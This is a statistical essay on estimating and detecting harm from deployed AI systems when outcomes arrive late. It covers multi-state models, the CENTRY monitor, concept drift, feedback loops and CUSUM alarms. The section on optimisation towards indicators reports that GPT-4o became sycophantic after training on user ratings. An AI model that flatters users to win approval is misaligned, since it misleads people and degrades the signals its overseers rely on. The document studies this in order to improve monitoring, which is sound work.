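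Medical statisticians have a better method, the *multi-state model*, which Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1985) and Kay (1986) first worked out for spaced observations. Jackson (2011), in *Multi-State Models for Panel Data*, describes msm, a widely used software package for fitting such models. The calculation has three steps:

- The analyst lists the states and the direct moves that are possible between them, and puts the unknown rate of each move into a matrix, Q.
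- The matrix exponential exp(tQ) gives the probability of being in each state a time *t* after each starting state. It includes every route between the two, however many unseen changes the route contains. The two-state formulas above are its simplest case.
- For every pair of successive observations of the same person, the software looks up the probability of what happened. It multiplies these probabilities together and searches for the Q that makes the product largest.

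Jackson's main example is 614 heart transplant recipients who were tested about once a year for disease in the new heart's arteries. On 44 occasions, a patient with no disease at one test had severe disease at the next. The model allows no direct move from none to severe, so it treats all 44 as having passed through the mild stage unseen and includes them when estimating how long that stage lasts. The estimated average was 1.6 years. This estimate is fairly precise because the stage usually lasts longer than the gap between tests. For the chatbot, with episodes lasting two months and interviews six months apart, the same software would run but would give very wide confidence intervals. *Estimation and Assessment of Markov Multistate Models with Intermittent Observations on Individuals* (Lawless and Nazeri Rad, 2015) uses numerical studies to show how the time between observations affects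 such estimates. A company could run similar simulations before choosing how often to interview.

The method can also use events that have an exact date. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025) gives the example of dementia research, in which doctors learn a patient's mental state only at assessments but know the exact date of death. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all the states the patient might have been in just before death. Companies could treat account closures the same way, since they know to the second when a user left but not whether the user was anxious at the time.

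Before fitting the model, an analyst has to decide which moves between states are possible, because the data rarely support a model in which every state can lead directly to every other. The analyst also has to decide whether the rate of leaving a state depends on the time already spent in it. The standard model assumes it doesn't, so someone who has been anxious for a year is as likely to recover next week as someone who became anxious yesterday. *Semi-Markov* models let the rate depend on that time, but they are hard to fit because spaced observations seldom show when the state began. *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025) offers a procedure intended to make such models practical in general software.

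Whether the standard calculation is valid also depends on how the observation dates were chosen. It is valid if somebody fixed the dates in advance, or if a doctor scheduled each visit based on the findings of the previous one. It is biased if people come in because of how they feel that day, unless the analyst also models why they came. The calculation is therefore valid for scheduled interviews, but users complain when something is wrong, so an analyst who treated complaints as scheduled observations would probably overestimate the harm.

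Most of these models also assume that one patient's changes are independent of another's. That is reasonable for heart disease, but a single faulty update could move thousands of chatbot users into the harmed state on the same day. A model with constant rates and independent users would spread that surge over the whole interval between observations and give too narrow a margin of error. The analyst can let the rates change on known release dates.

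### Adding frequent but unreliable readings

Basic multi-state models assume that every observation is correct. In the transplant data, 63 pairs of tests seemed to show that a patient's disease had improved. Jackson notes that a model with such recoveries is not medically realistic, and some of them may be wrong test results. A *hidden Markov model* allows for such errors by treating the true state as hidden and each reading as an imperfect sign of it. The *msm manual* gives the example of screening tests that misclassify patients.

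The same model can combine rare, accurate interviews with frequent automated ratings. When a rating arrives, the analyst uses *a* and *b* to calculate how the probability of harm has changed since the last reading, then updates that probability by Bayes' rule. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 7, as before, and an unflagged rating multiplies them by 1/3 (0.3/0.9). The table applies this to the chatbot users over the three months after their interview.

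| State at the interview | One rating, now: flagged | Monthly ratings: clear, clear, flagged | Monthly ratings: flagged three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 72% | 42% | 90% |
| Unharmed | 36% | 26% | 81% |

The two clear ratings are evidence that the first user had recovered, so the latest flag is more likely to be a mistake. After three flags, the interview hardly matters, because the two groups differ by only 9 points.

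The figures in the last column are right only if errors in the ratings are independent. A novelist who drafts bleak dialogue with the chatbot every month may be flagged three times for the same innocent reason. If errors always repeat like this, the second and third flags add very little information, and the figure for a user who was well at the interview should be much closer to 36 per cent than to 81.

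To use the method, the company needs to know the sensitivity and specificity of the ratings. It can measure both by comparing each interview with a rating from the same week. If it used a rating from three months later, it would count real changes in the user's state as classifier errors, and a good classifier would look poor.

Software can also estimate the error rates from the ratings alone, without interviews. It finds the two hidden states that best explain the pattern of flags, but neither state may correspond to harm. For a chatbot popular with students, the two states could be term time and holidays. Unless a company checks the states against interviews, it can't tell whether the one it labels "harmed" reflects harm or some other pattern in its classifier's flags.

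### Measurements that arrive late

Some quantities, such as the rate at which a system gives dangerous advice, drift up and down instead of switching between two states. Engineers track them with *state-space* models, which have one equation for how the hidden quantity changes and another for how each measurement relates to it. When both equations are linear and the random errors follow a normal distribution, the *Kalman filter* gives the best running estimate.

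When an accurate result for March arrives in June, the analyst corrects the March estimate and reruns the updates for April, May and June. Entering the result as a June measurement would pull the current estimate towards an old value. As with the reporting triangle, the database therefore needs both the date a result describes and the date it arrived.

How much the late result helps depends on how persistent the quantity is. In this example, the harm rate keeps 90 per cent of its deviation from the long-run average from one month to the next. The company also has monthly automated readings, whose errors have the same variance as the rate itself. The table shows how much uncertainty remains about the current rate, as a share of its long-run variance.

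| What the company knows | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| An exact result from three months ago | 47% |
| Monthly readings only | 30% |
| Both | 28% |

More months of readings would not bring the second figure below 30 per cent, because the rate keeps changing while the company measures it. Adding the exact result improves the estimate only slightly, but the company still needs accurate outcomes because these calculations assume that the readings are right on average. If the classifier has begun to understate harm, the filter's estimate will also be too low, but the calculated figure will still be 30 per cent. The company can detect that error only by checking against accurate outcomes.

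A filter also needs values for the persistence and the two error variances. An analyst who sets the persistence too high will give old results too much weight and mistake a sudden rise in harm for noise.

### Lasting harms, treatment and withdrawal

If *b* is 0, people do not recover, so a user who was in the harmed state three months ago is still in it now. This might be true of someone whose private records an agent has leaked. Because no episode ends between observations, even a yearly survey will eventually find every case among people it can still reach, although it will find them late and can date each one only to the year in which it began. A finding that someone was unharmed does go out of date. With *a* still at 0.05, 14 per cent of people who were unharmed three months ago are in the harmed state now.

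A problem can persist for years even when its severe episodes are brief. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023), in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation*, note that a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them after two years, while Coppersmith and colleagues found severe states that lasted hours. Both findings can hold if vulnerable people move in and out of severe states for years. A two-state model with one recovery rate can't represent this pattern. An old interview would still be quite useful for identifying who is at risk, though nearly useless for identifying who is in crisis tonight.

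Treatment can reverse what an old result implies about a user's current risk. If the company refers every anxious user it finds to a therapist, and this triples their recovery rate to 1.5 a month, their chance of being in the harmed state three months later falls to 4 per cent. That is lower than the 7 per cent for users who were well at the interview and got no help. A model that ignored the referrals would estimate the treated users' risk at 27 per cent, and a company relying on it would send help to the wrong people.

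Withdrawing a system changes the other rate, *a*, at which new episodes start. If the company shuts the chatbot down and no new episodes start, the share of users in the harmed state falls from 9.1 to 2.0 per cent in three months. A model that does not account for the shutdown would continue to predict 9.1 per cent. Setting *a* to 0 on the shutdown date fixes this only if the shutdown itself does no harm, and many users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If the shutdown does cause harm, the analyst needs separate rates for anxiety that the chatbot caused and distress at losing it.

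### CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies the idea of a hidden, changing state to the risk posed by an AI system. Its monitor uses only the system's inputs and outputs to estimate four hidden quantities, one for the fast-changing interaction with users and three for slower-changing risks from the system's data, hardware and models. It predicts the next exchange, measures how far the real one differs, updates its estimates of the three risks, and restricts whichever component seems to be at fault.

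Nobody has yet shown that CENTRY works on a real deployment. Banerjee and Raju say they have not validated it on large AI systems or benchmark data. Their one worked example is an imaginary assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, it answers confidently, without a source, that no special review is needed. The monitor had estimated a 4 per cent chance of such a reply. It then puts the probability of a raised data risk at 0.977, disables a poorly sourced database, requires two approved sources to agree, and predicts that this probability will fall to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities and the effect of the intervention themselves, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence that the monitor would find a real fault.

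They also prove a limit on the average time the monitor takes to detect a lasting rise in risk. The proof assumes that the monitor is given the size of the change as soon as it happens, so the limit excludes the time needed to discover that anything has changed, which is what a company most wants to know. The limit also applies only to large changes. If risk keeps 90 per cent of its deviation from one cycle to the next, the new level must exceed the alarm threshold by at least eight times the estimate's typical random movement per cycle. For a rise that starts two such movements below the threshold and would end ten above it, the limit is about 59 cycles, although the estimate would cross the threshold after two cycles if there were no noise.

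CENTRY assumes that risk changes slowly, so it is better suited to detecting a gradual decline in data quality than a fault that lasts an afternoon. It also compares the assistant's behaviour with a baseline period, so if the assistant gave the same bad advice throughout that period, the advice would not be surprising. Banerjee and Raju accept that surprise is not a measure of risk, and the monitor rates the three risks after every exchange, whether or not the exchange was unexpected. However, to learn which patterns indicate risk, the monitor relies on a database of past cases with evidence of their causes, and Banerjee and Raju expect this database to be small at first.

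The monitor may also be unable to distinguish its three risks. If poor data and a poor model lead to the same wrong answers, the outputs alone are not enough to identify the cause. Banerjee and Raju propose testing this by deliberately degrading one component at a time and checking that only its rating rises. This could show whether the monitor identifies the right component, but finding out whether a high rating means that more people are being hurt would require comparing the ratings with confirmed outcomes from a system in use.

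## When an indicator stops tracking the harm

Checking an indicator against confirmed outcomes shows only how well it tracked harm in the past. If outcomes take six months to confirm, the latest check describes the indicator as it was six months ago. Any estimate of harm since then that relies on the indicator assumes that it still works the same way.

### The error of an outdated correction

Let *f* be the indicator's average reading and *h* the true rate of harm, so the indicator's average error is *f* − *h*. An analyst who knows this error for an old period can subtract it from the current reading:

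estimate = f_now − (f_old − h_old)

Subtracting the true current rate, h_now, gives the error of the estimate:

error = (f_now − h_now) − (f_old − h_old)

The estimate is wrong by the amount that the indicator's average error has changed. A constant error of 5 points doesn't affect the estimate, but an error that grows from zero in January to 2 points in July makes it wrong by 2 points.

Suppose a classifier flags harmful conversations with an invented chatbot, and each outcome takes six months to confirm:

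| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| True rate of harm | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Average error of the classifier | +1.0 points | −1.0 points |
| Estimate using January's correction | 3.0% | 2.5% |

In July, the company concludes that harm has fallen by a sixth, but it has actually risen by half. The company will discover the mistake the following January, when it has July's outcomes.

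Ratios go out of date in the same way. If a hospital group used to log 20 near misses for every injury and now logs 10, an estimate of injuries based on the old ratio will be half the true figure.

Past data can be used to estimate how large the error might be. If the classifier's average error has never changed by more than 0.2 points a month, then at that rate it could change by up to 1.2 points during a six-month delay. But a new kind of change can be faster than any before it, and a 1.2-point margin would not have covered the 2-point change in the example.

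If the classifier overstates harm in conversations about fiction and understates it in conversations about health, its average error changes whenever the mix of topics does. This part of the problem is easy to fix by correcting the error for each topic separately. The rest usually has one of three causes: the world changes, developers optimise the system towards the indicator, or people act on the indicator's warnings and so change the outcome.

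### Concept drift

*Concept drift* is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet, and a chatbot keeps telling people to take two. Users ask the same questions and get the same answers, but the answers now cause overdoses.

In the study of card payments, Solozobov also tested whether monitors could detect several kinds of drift before outcomes arrived. Solozobov divided the transactions into a reference month and five later months, and trained a simple fraud model on the reference month. Three monitors then tracked 52 input features, the model's scores and its uncertainty. The table shows the results when Solozobov altered the data from the later months. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of frauds the model catches with the share of its alerts that are right.

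| Alteration | Months in which the monitors detected it | Model's F1 in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and fraud labels changed | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Fraud labels changed, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The monitors always detected the change that damaged the model least and never detected the one that damaged it most. In the last row, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, until recorded fraud made up only 0.2 per cent of transactions. The monitors gave the same readings as for the unaltered data.

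That result was certain in advance because none of the three monitors uses the labels. The same limit applies to every monitor that uses only inputs. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after a change, so does anything calculated from them, including the model's scores and confidence. An alarm is then no more likely after the change than before it, even with more data or several such monitors combined.

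Solozobov suggests that comparing two models' predictions could detect some concept drift. But if neither model has learned from newer outcomes, their rate of disagreement depends only on the inputs, so concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged won't affect it. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence have the same weakness, and they typically overestimate accuracy after concept drift.

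The perfect detection rates in the other two rows also depend on a comparison that a company could not make. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the combined monitoring score was at least 0.05 lower than the score for the same month without the change, but a company has no unaltered copy of its own data. It would need a fixed threshold, and the combined score fell below Solozobov's threshold of 0.5 in the fourth month even on unaltered data, because the score also falls as the confirmed outcomes age. The feature monitor alone would have worked better, since it stayed below its alarm level of 0.25 on unaltered data and reached at least 12.9 with added noise.

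Solozobov works alone and tested the monitors on one dataset with artificial noise, which may be easier to detect than natural drift. The blind periods of 30 to 180 days come from a separate simulation with assumed rates of decay, so the detection results don't show how the monitors would perform over a blind period of any particular length.

An indicator downstream of the decision, such as complaints, can respond to concept drift because it depends partly on what happened to people. Suppose a bank makes 70,000 decisions a week, and 10 per cent of wronged customers complain within days, along with 0.1 per cent of the others. If the share of wronged customers doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, weekly complaints rise from about 139 to 209. Chance typically moves the weekly total by about 12, so the bank could notice the rise in a week, even if every input looked normal.

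Solozobov lists complaints, overrides and manual review rates as possible indicators but did not test them. They take days or weeks to respond, and a new policy, a change in staffing or the time of year can also move them. The bank in the example would know that something had changed but would still have to find out whether more customers were being wronged or customers had become more willing to complain.

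### Optimisation towards the indicator

An indicator can also stop tracking harm because developers use it to improve the system. When they train or select models to improve the indicator, they reward any change that improves it, whether or not that change reduces harm.

In its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user.

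The tests before release did not reveal the problem. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

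A correction based on old data would fail in such a case. Suppose that with the old model, 10 per cent of conversations with a thumbs-down contained harmful advice, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Users gave a thumbs-down to 5 per cent of conversations, so the overall rate of harm was 1.45 per cent. After the update, users give a thumbs-down to only 3 per cent, and an estimate using the old rates would show harm falling to 1.27 per cent. But users now welcome some of the harmful advice, so the rate of harm among conversations without a thumbs-down has doubled to 2 per cent. With the rate among thumbs-down conversations still at 10 per cent, the true overall rate has risen to 2.24 per cent.

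OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. The problem was easy to notice, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A subtler change in a less popular product could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Early gains that reverse

An early signal can also point the wrong way because a change has opposite effects in the short and long term. Participants in the platform workshop thought that such reversals, though rare overall, were more common when a company changes how it ranks the quality or relevance of content, which is also a change that could harm users. Sigerson and colleagues give these examples:

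| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula | After 1 month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After 2 years, overall activity was lower |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time had recovered and was rising |
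| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In the first experiment, Facebook randomly chose a group of users and removed some of the terms that normally demote low-quality content in their feeds. Most of the effect came from removing the terms for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Clickbait presumably attracts clicks before people tire of it. A company that judged the change after one month would have kept it, and a company using a surrogate index based on first-month activity could have made the same mistake.

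These experiments measured activity, which matters to the company, rather than harm to users. People may spend more time on a service that is bad for them, so even the two-year result isn't a confirmed outcome in the sense used here. That result does show that waiting somewhat longer may not be enough, since YouTube's early result had reversed by three months but Facebook reported the reversal in the quality experiment only after two years.

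### Warnings that change the outcome

If software correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the records show a warning with no deterioration, so the warning looks like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis that led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner.

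Suppose software warns about 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 60 of those would deteriorate without extra treatment. Among the other 900, 18 would. Doctors treat 80 of the patients with warnings, including 52 of the 60, and 50 of the patients without warnings, including 8 of the 18. Treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations. The hospital could then calculate the software's accuracy in several ways:

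| | If nobody had extra treatment | All patients, as recorded | Untreated patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were right | 60% | 21% | 40% |
| All-clears that were right | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

The records make the warnings look less accurate than they are and the all-clears look more accurate. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two biases. Leaving out treated patients doesn't remove these biases, because doctors tend to treat the patients at highest risk.

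These biases also change as doctors learn to trust the software. If doctors ignored the warnings at first and later acted on them as in the example, the share of correct warnings would fall from 60 to 21 per cent, although the software had not changed. An analyst who used the old ratio of deteriorations to warnings to estimate how many patients deteriorate would get more than twice the true number.

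In their 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues prove that a hospital can still monitor the untreated patients if it compares patients with similar risk scores and one of two conditions holds:

- Among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment.
- Untreated patients differ from all patients with the same score, but by the same margin throughout.

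The second condition works because a constant margin cancels out when the analyst compares two periods, just as a constant error does in the corrected estimate. Growing trust in the software could break this condition by changing which patients go untreated.

Doctors' trust in the software also slows detection. If the software issues 100 warnings a month and doctors leave 20 of those patients untreated, the hospital needs 5 months to observe 100 untreated patients with warnings, but it needs 50 months if doctors trust the software more and leave only 2 untreated. Feng and colleagues studied this problem in simulations and tested their monitoring method on real surgical records, using software that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version of the software that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version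 stayed accurate.

Randomly assigning treatment removes the bias that arises when doctors choose whom to treat, but it doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes. In the 2023 paper's example, software predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and the treatment is a follow-up appointment. A hospital might reasonably assign those appointments at random, but it could not withhold antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis.

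A warning can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the software had previously rated as high-risk. Those readmissions then make the software's predictions appear correct.

Acting on a warning can move the recorded outcome and the harm in opposite directions. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a treatment programme that improves patients' health but raises their medical costs. An analyst who used costs as a measure of ill health would conclude that the programme had harmed the patients.

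Researchers have begun developing ways to separate these effects from outside changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists CB-PDD, a method designed to detect whether a model's own predictions caused a change in the data.

### What theory says about unstable indicators

Work on *delayed bandits* gives a more formal account of when early signals help. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's result. Its *regret* is how much worse it does in total than a learner that always chose the best action. In a delayed bandit, the results take time to arrive.

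*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) studies a problem in which a learner sees a signal immediately after each action and the reward *D* rounds later. The chance that each action produces each signal can change suddenly, but the average reward that follows a given signal stays the same. In the paper's example, the popularity of a recommended book changes, but the probability that someone who downloads it will read it does not.

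If the environment changes every *D* rounds, a learner that uses only rewards can't learn anything useful, because each reward is obsolete when it arrives. More generally, after *G* changes, its worst-case regret includes a cost for the delay that is proportional to:

(G + 1) × D

This holds until the regret reaches the maximum possible for the number of rounds. For a learner that uses the signals, the guarantee includes a delay term proportional to *S* × (*D* + 1), where *S* is the number of possible signals and *D* is the delay in rounds. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, 20 changes and 3 signals, the first expression gives 21,000 and the second gives about 3,000. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are not exact losses. The second does not grow with the number of changes, because the learner can keep using what it knows about how signals relate to rewards.

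That advantage depends on rewards being linked to the signals in the way the method assumes. Vernade and colleagues tested what happens when some rewards are unrelated to the signals, using two actions and no delay. When this was true of 10 per cent of rounds, their method did as well as one that ignored signals. At 30 per cent, the action with the better signals had the lower average reward, 0.52 compared with 0.56. Their method failed to find the better action, while the method that ignored signals found it. In a test with sudden changes and a delay of 500 rounds, their method still did much better than the alternatives when few rewards were unrelated to the signals, but no method did well when half or more were.

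Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out which link has to be stable. With *K* actions, *S* signals, a delay of *d* rounds and *T* rounds in total, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is roughly:

| Link from signal to outcome | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Can change arbitrarily | √((K + d)T) |
| Stable | √((K + min(S, d))T) |

The first formula is the same as for a learner with no signals, so in the worst case an early signal does not help if its link to the outcome is unstable. This holds whether or not the link from action to signal is stable. With 4 actions, 3 signals and a delay of 200 rounds, a stable link from signal to outcome reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of about 5.

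The proof for the unstable case uses two signals. One action always produces the second signal, and all the others produce the first. The signal therefore gives the learner no information beyond which kind of action it just took, so the learner has to wait for the outcome to find out whether that action was a good choice.

The number of possible signals also matters, because the learner has to learn what each one means. If there are more signals than rounds of delay, the signals don't help in the worst case. The fixed-delay version of Esposito and colleagues' algorithm uses a signal in place of the outcome only after receiving at least *d* outcomes for that signal. A company might start with a few broad categories of complaint, since it would need many more confirmed outcomes to learn what hundreds of narrow ones mean.

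These results concern a learner trying to choose well, not a monitor trying to detect harm. They also compare a fixed link with one that can change without limit, but most real links probably change slowly or occasionally. In those cases, an early signal can be useful as long as somebody keeps checking it.

### Checks on an indicator

Each available check detects different failures and has its own delay:

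| Check | What it can reveal | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Back-test on confirmed outcomes | Past changes in the indicator's error, whatever their cause | The full outcome delay |
| Random audit of recent cases | Errors that experts can recognise before the outcome is known | Days to months, depending on how many cases they review |
| Long-running comparison group | Reversals, and effects that bypass the indicator | As long as the effect takes to appear |
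| Withheld indicator | Optimisation towards the other indicators | The time the withheld indicator takes to respond |

A *back-test* repeats the estimate for each past period, using only the data available at the time, and compares it with the outcomes that arrived later. It measures what matters most, how the indicator's error has changed, but too late to correct the current estimate. In the chatbot example, a back-test would not find July's error until the following January. Analysts can start with the outcomes that arrive first, but those may not be representative of the rest.

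A *random audit* is much faster when experts can judge a case without waiting. Suppose the company has reviewers check 500 randomly chosen conversations from July. The true rate of harm is 4.5 per cent and the estimate is 2.5 per cent, so the audit has about a three in four chance of finding more harm than random variation could explain if the estimate were right. If the team can review only 100 conversations a month, reviewing 500 takes five months. The sample has to include unflagged conversations to reveal harm that the classifier misses.

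Solozobov's simulation suggests checking outcomes at least every 30 days rather than waiting for complete results. That interval depends on the simulation's assumed rate of decay, so another organisation would need to calculate its own. An early audit also can't establish every outcome. For example, reviewers can recognise dangerous medical advice without knowing whether a user will follow it.

A *comparison group* keeps the old version of a product while other users get the new one. The workshop participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Quicker substitutes are less reliable. Chen found, for example, that checking whether two estimates disagreed usually missed the problem. But a comparison group can take years to produce a result, and keeping one is hard to justify once there is good evidence that either version is hurting people.

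A *withheld indicator* is one that developers don't use for training or for choosing between versions. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o came close to being one, because nobody had trained the model to satisfy those testers. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such judgements even when user trials look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests should catch a repeat of the problem. But if developers keep adjusting models until they pass, the tests will become another target for optimisation, and the company will need a new withheld indicator.

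## How soon an alarm can be raised

Even an indicator that tracks harm well goes up and down by chance, so anyone monitoring it has to decide how large a rise should trigger an alarm. Requiring a larger rise lowers the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often a monitor reports a rise in harm when none has occurred. But it also lengthens the *alarm delay*, which is the time from a rise in harm to the alarm that reports it.

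### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A significance test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time an analyst runs it, and monitoring means running it repeatedly. If a company tests each month's complaints against the usual level, and the underlying complaint rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, in the first year and 71 per cent over two years.

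Testing all the data since launch, instead of one month at a time, makes false alarms build up more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. But an analyst who never stops testing will still eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrated this on simulated yes-or-no data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated an ordinary confidence limit that should be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and it met that standard when they calculated it once per run. When they recalculated it as each run grew to 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10 per cent.

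The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among all planned tests, so an analyst who plans 100 tests runs each at 0.05 per cent. This controls false alarms, but it treats the tests as if they had no data in common. It therefore requires more evidence than necessary, which delays real alarms too.

### How a cumulative sum works

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from month to month. The analyst first chooses the usual level of harm, λ₀, and a raised level worth detecting, λ₁. Each month's count then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable that count is at the raised level than at the usual one. If harms occur independently, their monthly count follows a *Poisson* distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the score for a count of *x* is:

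score = x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

The analyst adds each score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, *b*. The invented example below has a usual level of 10 harms a month, a raised level of 15 and a threshold of 4.6. A month with *x* harms scores 0.405*x* − 5, so the total rises in months with 13 or more harms. The true level rises to 15 at the start of month 4.

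| Month | Harms | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 13 | +0.27 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 17 | +1.89 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 12 | −0.13 | 3.52 |
| 8 | 18 | +2.30 | 5.82 (alarm) |

A rule that judged each month separately would need a limit of about 19 harms to keep false alarms below one in 100 months, and none of these months reaches that limit. Without the reset to zero, several good years would build up a large negative total, and a new problem would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound.

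With a threshold of *b*, the average time between false alarms is at least e^b months. The monitor in the example has a threshold of 4.6, and e^4.6 is about 100, so it raises a false alarm at most once in 100 months on average. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the standard result that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to it. Raising *b* from 4.6 to 6.9 would make false alarms ten times rarer and increase the detection delay by only half.

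Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated readings whose average rises after the 500th, by too little to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings after the change, though the average delay for so small a change would be a few times longer. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

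### Estimating the alarm delay

After a lasting rise, the running total climbs by a fairly steady average amount each month. Adding the time that outcomes take to arrive gives an approximation:

alarm delay ≈ outcome delay + *b* / *I*

Here *I* is the information gained per month, meaning the average monthly score after the rise. For Poisson counts it is:

I = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The second term of the approximation is close to the best that any method can do while rarely raising false alarms. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) credits Gary Lorden with showing this in 1971.

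Suppose a fault in a chatbot raises confirmed harms from 10 to 15 a month, and each harm takes six months to confirm. The same fault immediately raises complaints from 1,000 to 1,050 a month. The table compares three monitors with the same threshold of 4.6.

| What the company monitors | Outcome delay | Information per month | Alarm delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harms | 6 months | 1.08 | 10.3 months |
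| Complaints, if they vary as a Poisson count | None | 1.23 | 3.7 months |
| Complaints, if their variance is four times as large | None | 0.31 | 15.0 months |

In the second row, tracking complaints raises the alarm more than six months sooner, almost entirely because complaints arrive without delay. Complaints rise by only 5 per cent while harms rise by 50 per cent, but there are so many complaints that the two signals provide similar amounts of information per month.

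The third row is probably more realistic for many companies. Outages, holidays and news stories make complaints rise and fall together, so their monthly total varies more than it would if they were independent. A Poisson count with a mean of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 32, so a rise of 50 is larger than the usual monthly fluctuation. If the variance is four times as large, the standard deviation is 63, and the same rise is within the usual fluctuation. Each month then provides a quarter of the information, and complaints raise the alarm later than confirmed harms do. The two signals raise it equally early when the variance of complaints is about 2.7 times their mean. A company can estimate this ratio from past monthly totals before it relies on complaints for an early alarm.

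An analyst who wrongly assumes a Poisson count will get alarms sooner, but many of them will be false. If the variance is four times as large as the Poisson model assumes and the company updates the total monthly, a CUSUM with the Poisson scores and a threshold of 4.6 would raise a false alarm about every 16 months, instead of at most once every 100 months.

For small rises, doubling the size of the rise cuts the detection time to about a quarter, because the information is roughly the square of the increase divided by twice the variance. If complaints doubled to 2,000 a month, even a CUSUM tuned to a 5 per cent rise would reach its threshold in about three days, provided the company updated it daily. The same monitor might never reliably detect a rise to 1,020, because its scores are negative on average until complaints exceed about 1,025 a month.

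The approximation has three other limits:

- It assumes that the rise lasts. A faulty version that is live for one week and raises complaints by 5 per cent would probably never trigger the alarm.
- It assumes constant exposure. If the number of users grows by 5 per cent, complaints will also reach 1,050, so the analyst has to scale λ₀ and λ₁ to each month's use.
- It assumes that every harm takes exactly six months to confirm. If some arrive sooner, a nowcast of the incomplete months could bring the alarm forward.

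### The cost of watching many indicators

A company that can't tell in advance which indicator will respond may watch many at once. If each of 20 monitors raises a false alarm once in 100 months, the company will get one about every five months. To keep the overall rate at one in 100 months, the company has to limit each monitor to one false alarm in 2,000 months, which means raising the threshold from ln(100), or 4.6, to ln(2,000), or 7.6. The table gives the resulting alarm delays for the same fault.

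| Number of indicators | Threshold | Complaints, Poisson | Complaints, four times the variance | Confirmed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.7 months | 15.0 months | 10.3 months |
| 20 | 7.6 | 6.2 months | 24.7 months | 13.0 months |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 9.4 months | 37.5 months | 16.6 months |

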